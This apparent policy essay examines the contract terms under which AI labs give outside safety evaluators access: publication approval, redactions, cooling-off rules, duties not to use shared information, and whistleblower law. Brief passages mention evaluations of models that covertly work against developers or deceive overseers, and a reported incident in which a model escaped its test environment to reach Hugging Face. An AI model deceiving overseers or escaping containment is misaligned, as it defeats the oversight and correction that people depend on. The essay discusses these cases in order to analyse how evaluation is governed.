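METR's reports illustrate how approval has worked. METR (2025) reviewed experiments that OpenAI had run before releasing its model gpt-oss-120b, and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. OpenAI says it reviews such reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A lawyer can do that, but a communications team also protects the company's image, and an evaluator who knows this may soften a finding without being asked.

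In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, because they feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

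Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

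On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Those in the third also get access close to an employee's. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards.

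METR is the only group known to be in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with these staff as they would with colleagues in alignment, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

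Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as off limits to METR, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News describe them as information Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The second arrangement would be much better for METR, which could then take the information into account even if it had to leave it out of the report.

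OpenAI announced its own programme with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the announcements at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises each group's role.

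| Arrangement | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for one narrow review | The agreed topic | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Less than an employee sees | No approval; the evaluator can challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Laptops, offices and internal systems for six staff | Customer data, privileged material and architecture, in some accounts | Same as the second tier |
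| OpenAI and Apollo | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | Saved versions of a model, test results and monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment is not yet settled | OpenAI says that reports will follow |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Alignment tests, their results and selected models for six weeks | The agreed tests; wider access planned for early 2027 | No results about models kept for internal use |
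| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Training and alignment work | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions.

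Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's careless remark published as a finding. It also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that employees are most likely to offer informally, such as a worry that managers have ignored a problem.

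Little is public about what these groups may later do with the knowledge they gain. This matters most for Goodfire, a business that will use its own interpretability platform at OpenAI and could presumably improve it with what it learns there. The terms in the 2025 excerpts would prevent Goodfire from using its work product commercially. If its agreement has a similar clause, someone will have to decide which improvements came from its work at OpenAI. Without one, Goodfire would have a much weaker duty of non-use than the nonprofits that signed the earlier form.

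### Keeping knowledge away from rivals

Both labs worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' sources. One source described two remedies under discussion. Lab employees would observe the evaluators as they work, and nobody embedded at one lab could work at another at the same time.

Observing an evaluator should discourage her from copying files, but it would also discourage employees from speaking frankly to her. METR publicly asked for private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its tiers, and a company can hardly offer private interviews while an observer sits in the room. Observation also can't stop the evaluator from remembering what she learns.

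The effect of the second remedy depends on whether it applies to individuals or organisations. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on organisations would stop one of the most experienced evaluators from working with one of the two companies. A ban on individuals would be less disruptive, but it works only if METR can keep its two teams separate.

METR already has an information barrier for this kind of purpose. Its policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names. Only researchers who work directly on an unreleased model may know about it. They refer to it by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they work in a separate copy of METR's code that other colleagues cannot open.

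New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn not to confirm even that METR lacks access to a model, since a listener who hears enough denials can work out which models it does have access to. METR also runs background checks on people it hires and logs slips and near misses.

METR says these measures are mainly meant to prevent leaks, but they also limit use, because a researcher who doesn't know a secret can't act on it. They do much less to restrain researchers inside the silo, who keep what they know when they resign. Confidentiality agreements also can't prevent theft. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A lab that negotiates access should probably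 care as much about the evaluator's computer security as about the evaluator's promises.

Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller set of protections. A lab could vet evaluators, supervise their work, keep them physically away from unrelated operations, limit what they take offsite and set cooling-off periods by contract. The first four reduce what evaluators see or carry out of the building, and only the cooling-off period deals with what they remember.

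Banking and auditing already have cooling-off rules, but their aim is to stop people from going easy on a company that may soon employ them. If a senior examiner was in charge of examining a bank for at least two of her last twelve months at the regulator, a 2004 American law bars her from taking paid work at that bank for a year after she leaves. The law doesn't stop her from joining a competing bank. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

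AI labs fear that an evaluator will leave for a competitor. The banking rule, if copied exactly, would bar an evaluator who had assessed Lab A from working there for a year but let her join Lab B the next day. A rule designed to address the labs' fear would keep her away from Lab B but let Lab A hire her immediately. The public has good reason to want both restrictions. When Lab A and the evaluator negotiate, neither has much reason to ask for a ban on her joining Lab A, although her employer might, since its reputation for independence is at stake.

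Even a restriction that everyone wants may be hard to enforce. The rule for bank examiners is a statute, so it applies whether or not they agreed to it. A cooling-off period for AI evaluators would exist only in a contract, and California courts would probably refuse to enforce it. Testing groups there could instead pay a bonus to evaluators who stay for six months after an assignment. An evaluator could still leave after the six months, but by then the unreleased score would often be public and the short-term plans out of date.

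### Findings without the evidence

Some information is both a valuable secret and the best evidence of a risk. If a lab has found a way to make its models improve much faster, competitors would want to know how, and so would anyone judging whether the lab's safety work can keep up.

METR ran into this problem at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when it had access to unpublished benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for these conclusions.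 Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

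McCandlish's second reason should matter to people who share Leong's concerns, because they also want to keep knowledge about capabilities from spreading. But the company making this argument also profits from the secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. This unflattering finding is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its power to suppress METR's conclusions. However, the redactions did limit how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

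METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with that study, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was removed. This right is modest but valuable, because readers who would otherwise not know that key evidence was missing can discount the conclusion or press the company for more.

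Terms this favourable are recent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review. It made no redactions, and their conclusions did not change during the company's review, though they changed some wording. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what it notes. So companies often have more power over a report than they use. But these reports were all published, and the public might never have heard of one that a company vetoed.

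Evaluators' concern about future access may influence what they write more than a developer's formal power to redact does. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A better publication clause would not remove that worry, because the company would still decide whether to invite them again.

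In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She writes that the science of whether people could lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor can keep a client's books private because other accountants know how the auditor checked them, but when METR estimates how fast a company is improving, other researchers would need to see the data to judge whether the method made sense. Confidentiality therefore does more harm in AI evaluation than in an established profession, and a contract that satisfies both the lab and the evaluator may still leave everyone else unable to learn from the result.

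### Who writes the terms

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and an evaluator who turns down a company's terms can't examine its models some other way. This is a problem for the claim that evaluators can simply refuse bad terms. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

OpenAI's November agreements are an example of this imbalance. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if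 an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR also got a narrower study than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. He had asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

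Money also gives the labs some leverage. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, but it receives access and free use of models. A group that built its research around such access would find it hard to end the arrangement.

Still, an established evaluator can negotiate favorable terms. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report in June, but by October it had an agreement under which Anthropic could not veto its findings. Public pressure after the Hugging Face incident and METR's reputation surely helped. SecureBio has not obtained the same terms. A newcomer that discovers something embarrassing under a first-tier agreement must ask the company for permission to publish it, while hoping to be promoted to a higher tier.

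Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and set out conditions that would make them credible. In September 2026 evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have since signed.

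These efforts weaken the claim that contracts make common norms unnecessary. If every group negotiates alone, a lab can choose the one that accepts the weakest terms. A shared minimum works only if evaluators refuse to go below it. That refusal is a professional norm, though it governs which agreements evaluators sign rather than how they use information. The demands in the letter concern what labs owe evaluators. A standard could also require evaluators to promise to use private information only for the assessment, which might make it easier for labs to grant access.

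### Conversations that nobody can sign for

People can make a contract only if they know they are making one. An embedded evaluator signs an agreement before she gets her laptop, but it would be impractical for a forecaster to present one during a dinner conversation.

A forecasting group could sign a general agreement with each laboratory, but it would cover only conversations the laboratory approves of. A researcher who talks without permission can't ask the forecaster for a written promise without creating evidence against herself, and her employer won't write one to protect her. Sources also risk being fired. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi. Whistleblower laws may protect someone who reports a crime, but they do little for someone who is only helping a forecaster understand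 the field.

An unwritten norm may be the only protection these sources have. That is a weakness in the contractual view, and it affects the conversations Leong cared about most. When a company does approve, however, a contract can make people more open than a norm would. Anthropic's staff can speak to METR's team without wondering whether they are allowed to, because Anthropic has told them to treat the team much like colleagues.

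Contracts also work poorly for tacit knowledge. After some months at Anthropic, METR's staff will presumably have learned how its engineers get better results from AI agents. A clause like OpenAI's, which covers "knowledge" about "programming techniques", would forbid them to use this elsewhere. But none of them could list everything they had learned, so neither they nor Anthropic could tell when they had broken the clause. The labs can avoid part of the problem by showing evaluators less, such as by running some tests inside a secure enclave, but an embedded assessment is useful largely because the evaluator sees how people work.

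### Lab A copies OpenAI's form

Lab A could copy OpenAI's published terms word for word into its agreement with the evaluator and her employer. Her bet on the release date would then be a clear breach, because the terms would allow her to use the unreleased score only for the assessment. Lab A would not have to prove that the score was a trade secret or that she had deceived anyone. It might recover very little, though, since it lost nothing. Adding a clause that requires her to hand over any winnings would fix this.

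She could join Lab B immediately, but could not use the score there until Lab A published it. The failed method would be harder to deal with, because it is probably a trade secret and the two-year limit does not cover trade secrets. A fixed end date for her duty would be better for both sides. When she leaves, Lab A could give her a short list of sensitive subjects, with the month her duty on each one ends, and she could promise to stay out of Lab B's decisions on those subjects until then. If the list included some methods that worked, Lab B could not tell from her silence which one had failed.

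The company that sells training tasks would raise a question about who owns them. Any tasks she wrote while testing Lab A's unreleased model would be work product. She could use them for research with Lab A's approval but could not sell them. She would own the tasks she had written before the visit if she could prove when she wrote them, so she should keep dated copies. She could also write new tasks, within the same limits as under the other rules. If Lab A's engineers had shown her a technique, a co-founder who had never been inside Lab A might be free to invent the same technique, but only without her help.

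Nothing in OpenAI's excerpts would stop her from founding that company. Lab A could add a clause against it, but Lab A trains models and may want to buy the tasks.

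## The case against broad limits on use

Most people who reject Leong's norm accept access agreements. If the evaluator signed Lab A's terms in return for access, almost everyone agrees that she should keep her word. But those who favour freedom of use say that people who have promised nothing owe only what the law requires.

The main argument against broad limits is that the person who shares information is best placed to set terms. She knows which facts are sensitive before she speaks, and she can ask for a promise or keep quiet. Her listener can't weigh the terms attached to something he hasn't heard, and he can't unlearn it afterwards. If a duty came with the information automatically, people could restrict his work by telling him things he never asked to know. For example, a lab could brief a promising researcher on a dozen unfinished projects and then object whenever he worked on anything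 similar.

Broad limits would also block uses that most people in AI safety want. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former lab staff which suggest that some safety research never leaves the companies. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to extreme risks, although Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company publishes most of its research on such risks. Labs may leave research unpublished for innocent reasons, such as lack of time, but a lab can also profit from being the only one with a safe product. Another former OpenAI employee said breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". If a researcher moves from Lab A to Lab B and brings a better way to catch models that deceive their overseers, she uses Lab A's work to help its competitor, but she probably also makes the public safer.

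### How Leong answered his critics

An Epoch employee told Leong that his attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people would use what they learned for the purposes they thought best, and that the field would suffer if it relied on forecasts from committed safety advocates. Leong replied that he was talking about whom to hire and fund, not whose forecasts to believe. He said that an applicant was free to say he might use what he learned to found an AI start-up, but that nobody had to hire him.

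Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that a group could hire people with varied views and also ensure that none of them later acted on those views. Leong thought it could. He endorsed a reply he had ChatGPT write, which proposed hiring people with a range of beliefs but agreeing in advance which actions would betray the group's mission. Journalists with different politics, for example, all agree not to take bribes from the people they cover. Bouchard answered that a weak norm would not prevent a start-up like Mechanize, while a strong one would put off the non-conformists the group wanted.

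The comparison with journalists fails because no journalist, whatever her politics, thinks bribes are good for her readers. But Matthew Barnett thinks faster AI is good for the public, so a rule against founding AI companies would screen out people like him even if it never mentioned their beliefs. Bouchard's objection is weaker against a narrow promise about information, because Barnett could promise to keep a source's remarks out of his product without changing his mind about AI.

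It is also unclear how much Epoch shared the mission that Leong accused its former staff of undermining. Epoch's founder, Jaime Sevilla, wrote during the controversy that he supported faster AI development on balance. But he seems to have said so openly only after the launch, and people who had spoken to Epoch earlier may have assumed otherwise.

Another commenter compared the founders' departure to an employee leaving Coca-Cola for better pay at Pepsi. Coca-Cola might raise salaries, but it would have little reason to overhaul its hiring and would have to accept that colleagues sometimes follow their own interests. The example is awkward because PepsiCo sued when William Redmond left for Quaker, and won. A drinks company also pays for its own research and bears most of the loss when someone leaves. But forecasters get some of their information free from people who want to help them, and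 those people may feel used if that information ends up in a product.

The same commenter made a much stronger argument about people who left OpenAI over safety concerns. A ban on using information against its provider's interests would apply to them too. The commenter asked whether they should use what they learned at OpenAI only in ways OpenAI would approve of. A doctor's duty of confidentiality covers a fairly definite set of facts about a patient, but this ban would cover nearly everything a person learned at work. The commenter thought it would be hard to understand and burdensome to follow.

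Leong did not answer the question about OpenAI directly. He said it depended on details such as how bad and how rare an action was. When he explained that the founders' offence was to accelerate AI recklessly, the commenter asked why he had not said so at the start instead of talking about trust and a commons. Leong said both ideas were still useful for understanding the damage.

His answer explains why he would condemn Mechanize's founders and not OpenAI's critics, but it depends on his judgment of what each group used its knowledge for. Barnett could apply the same test and reach the opposite result, so the test can't support a norm that both men would accept. A duty to use information only for the purpose it was shared for is more impartial. But OpenAI's critics would have breached it too, because OpenAI didn't share its research with staff so that they could campaign against the company.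 Anyone who wants to protect those critics needs an exception for warnings.

### Samin's request to Habryka

In November 2025 two people in AI safety argued publicly over a request not to use information. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven. Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, complained that people might regret having dealt with Habryka.

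Mikhail Samin went to see Habryka about a project they were both helping with, and told him about the plans of a third party who was also involved. He hoped Habryka would coordinate with the third party, whom Habryka disliked more than Samin had realised. Afterwards, Samin messaged Habryka, asking him not to act on the information except to talk to or coordinate with the third party.

*Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, a revised version of Samin's post, quotes the reply Habryka sent him a week later: "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". Habryka wrote that he wouldn't make the information public but would consider it in his own plans. He added that people could ask him in advance to keep something confidential, but that he would usually refuse.

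Samin says he asked only that Habryka not use the information against the third party, and that Habryka was free to tell other people. Samin believes trustworthy people should be able to promise this even to their enemies, because two sides with a common goal may otherwise be unable to share the facts they need to cooperate. He supports whistleblowing, but says these plans revealed no wrongdoing. According to Samin, Habryka said he had already told some people.

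Habryka called the request "much stronger than confidentiality". He argued that someone who keeps a secret can still take it into account when making plans, but Samin wanted him to avoid any plan that would predictably hurt the third party. He didn't see how he could do this in practice, since in a conflict he would rely on everything he understood about the world. His policy is to honour a request made after the information was shared if he would have agreed to it beforehand. If not, the other person can offer him something in return, and otherwise he uses his own judgement. He said he had treated the information as sensitive and did not think he had done anything with it that Samin would dislike. He also said much of the post was false and that it felt like retaliation.

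Neither the duty to keep information secret nor the duty not to use it includes the other, so Habryka and Samin could each be right about his own position. A reporter would find secrecy harder because her job is to publish, while a competitor would find non-use harder. Habryka was at odds with the third party, so non-use was probably harder for him. Samin also asked for more in his original message than he later described. Taken literally, the message ruled out every use except coordination, even harmless ones.

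Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, thought this kind of bargain needs agreement in advance, and that people should rarely agree to it. Information is worth less to you if you can't use it against a rival, but you still have the trouble of keeping it separate in your mind. Another commenter, Simon Lermen, pointed out that a secret can force the listener to lie or make dealings with other people awkward. Habryka wanted people to become "calibrated about the cost of sharing information with strings attached". Joern Stoehler, on the other side, said he was now slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka, and thought a more flexible policy would have done less harm overall.

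Samin applied a still wider rule to himself. He was about to join a writing programme at Lighthaven, and he published his complaint at the beginning so that he would not use the skills he gained there against the organisers. As a result, he hurried the post and admitted he wasn't particularly satisfied with it. His rule follows from the idea that nobody should use what they gain from a collaboration against those who provided it, though most people would think it excessive. Applied this broadly, the idea restricts the use of even general skills and knowledge.

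The dispute supports asking first. Habryka had no chance to refuse the information, and Samin could have learned Habryka's policy by asking one question before speaking. But a listener who means to use what he hears against someone could also say so, and in a conversation about a shared project it would be decent to do so.

### Former staff who want to warn the public

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees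 from the promise unless it was mutual.

The terms went beyond confidentiality, since they could stop a former employee from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wanted the freedom to warn people, but accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets.

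Kokotajlo has since become a forecaster, and his sense of how a leading lab works presumably helps make his forecasts worth reading. If he owed OpenAI a broad duty not to use what he learned there, he could not do that work even if he never revealed a secret. Leong wants to protect forecasters, but this duty would stop some of the best-informed ones from forecasting.

American law gives people in this position only partial protection. Under section 1833(b) of title 18, which Congress added in 2016, people are not liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The section covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and an employer who omits notice of this immunity from a confidentiality agreement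 cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and the section does not mention claims for breach of contract.

California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the largest AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law restricts contracts and policies that gag a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while improving a model's coding may therefore not qualify, and an evaluator who works for an outside group probably doesn't either.

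The largest developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to CalMatters, an employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update her monthly and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary.

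The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It also allows California to receive a warning without making a company's secrets public. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public-records requests, and state officials must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets before they pass a report on.

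Congress has considered broader protection but has not enacted it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected him if he had warned a government body.

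Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending in early November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July, when a motion to move ahead got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. In the House, a draft AI package had its own whistleblower provisions. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the package was split into 11 bills and that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

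| Rule | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b), in force | Anyone facing a trade-secret claim | A suspected violation of law | An official or lawyer in confidence; a court under seal |
| SB 53, in force | Employees who work on critical safety risks | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, some colleagues |
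| Grassley's bill, pending | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | A substantial and specific danger, a security vulnerability or a violation of federal law | The federal government, including Congress, or the company |

None of these rules gives a former employee a general right to speak to the press. They protect people who report something, but a duty of non-use would also restrict how former staff use their knowledge when they report nothing. The rules would not protect a former employee who drew on her experience to choose a research topic or advise a campaign. If the field adopted a broad duty of non-use, it would have to write its own exceptions.

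### What it costs to restrict movement

People who favour freedom of use can also cite research on non-compete agreements, in which workers promise not to work for a rival. A non-compete is cruder than a duty of non-use, but both are meant to stop workers from taking knowledge with them when they leave.

The law professor Ronald Gilson started much of this research in 1999, when he compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, but California had refused to since 1872. Gilson argued that this let engineers in Silicon Valley carry know-how between companies and into start-ups, which helped the region pull ahead. His argument is plausible, but a comparison of two places can't isolate the effect of one law. Many Route 128 companies made minicomputers, for example, and would have suffered from the rise of the personal computer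 under either law.

Michigan provided a better test in 1985, when its legislature passed a new antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed the state's ban on non-competes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan, before and after the change, with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. They reported in 2009 that Michigan inventors became 8.1% less likely to change employers, relative to the comparison group. The decline was steeper among inventors with narrow specialities or skills tied to one firm, and many AI researchers fit that description.

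Marx and Fleming, working with Jasjit Singh, later found that the change also led inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest among those with the most influential work. A safety group that imposed much stricter limits than similar groups might lose its best people in the same way.

Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay studied the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, which PepsiCo used to keep Redmond out of his new job. Their 2018 paper compared inventors in states whose courts had adopted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, before and after the change. Stronger protection for employers reduced innovation, as measured by patents. They found no support for the usual explanation, that inventors who stay in their jobs combine fewer ideas. The results fitted better with the explanation that inventors who can't easily leave have less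 incentive to prove their quality to other employers.

The broadest recent evidence comes from a 2023 study by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei. It examined every change between 1991 and 2014 in how strictly American states enforced non-competes. An average-sized tightening reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Measures of patent quality suggested that real inventions were lost, not just worthless patents. In theory, companies might do more research if they didn't fear losing staff to rivals, but any such gain was too small to offset the loss.

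These studies are good evidence against long cooling-off periods, but weaker evidence against a duty of non-use, because that duty still lets people change jobs. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because companies publish much of it as papers or keep it secret. Economists treat slower innovation as harmful, while Leong would welcome slower progress in AI capabilities.

A norm for safety collaborators would be a poor way to slow AI. It would not bind most of the engineers who build models, and they could keep moving between labs. It would mainly restrict people who move between labs and safety groups. Nothing in the studies suggests that safety research would escape the damage that restrictions do to other research.

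### An exception for warnings

Leong's supporters could reply that a norm against misuse can forbid people to use private information for capabilities work while still allowing them to use it to warn the public or the government of danger. A start-up like Mechanize would violate such a norm, but OpenAI's former staff would not.

One test of whether this exception is impartial is whether it also covers insiders who reveal that a danger has been exaggerated. A former employee might know that her company exaggerated a danger, perhaps to win rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If the norm lets people reveal that a model is more dangerous than the company admits, but not that it is less dangerous than the company claims, the public will hear mostly alarming news from insiders. Barnett could fairly object that such an exception was written to favor his opponents.

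This problem can be solved without deciding whether faster AI is good. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they overstate or understate it, and lets covered employees report violations. A norm could use the same test and protect anyone who corrects a serious misstatement about safety or reports a specific danger, provided they reasonably believe what they say.

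Extending the exception from disclosures to other uses is harder. Kokotajlo's forecasts draw on his experience at OpenAI, but most aren't reports of a specific danger. If the exception covers any use that a person sincerely thinks will make AI go better, Barnett can claim it for Mechanize. Limiting it to uses meant to slow AI down would favor people who want slower AI development. A ban on profiting seems more neutral, but it would apply to a former employee who takes a salary from a campaign group as well as one who founds a start-up.

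Some information would also have both safety and commercial value. Suppose Lab A's costly training method failed because it taught the model to deceive its overseers. If the evaluator warned Lab B, she might prevent a serious accident, but she would also save a competitor months of work. She could instead tell, in confidence, a government body, which could warn other developers without naming Lab A. But even a vague warning would have to describe the method well enough for them to avoid it.

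## Whether people can set aside what they know

Oliver Habryka turned down Mikhail Samin's request partly because he did not see how he could carry it out. If people generally cannot set aside what they know, they cannot fulfil a duty not to use it, however sincerely they promise to.

This objection is wrong for some uses, because people can avoid acting on a fact without forgetting it. An evaluator who knows Lab A's unreleased score can choose not to bet on the release date. Ignoring the fact is much harder when she has to make a decision anyway. At Lab B she must recommend a training method, set a target for her team and write test tasks, and the duty requires her to do all this as if she had never visited Lab A.

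American judges and jurors face a similar task when they hear inadmissible evidence, and researchers have tested how well they do it.

### Judges who tried to ignore evidence

For *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave written cases to 265 judges at five training conferences. Some judges read only the admissible evidence, while others also read a piece of information they were supposed to disregard. The researchers then compared the two groups' decisions.

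In one case, a man convicted of possessing methamphetamine agreed to help prosecutors, who promised not to use anything he told them against him. He revealed that he had helped make the drug and had put a teenager at risk, and the prosecutors then asked for a longer sentence because of what he had said. Thirteen of the fifteen judges who read this refused the request. But those thirteen still gave him 85.9 months on average, while all but one of the judges who had never heard about the teenager gave 78 months, the shortest sentence in the guidelines.

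Dollar figures had an even larger effect. In a case about a man who had lost an arm, some judges learned during failed settlement talks that he had demanded $10 million. Although the instructions reminded them that settlement talks are not evidence, these judges awarded him $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who heard no figure. In another version he had demanded only $175,000, and judges who heard that figure awarded $612,000 on average, compared with about $1.4 million from those who did not.

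Judges also struggled to disregard information they had ruled inadmissible. In a contract dispute, 56% of judges who saw only the admissible evidence found for the plaintiff. The figure was 29% among judges who heard the plaintiff admit to his lawyer that he had no case but ruled the conversation privileged.

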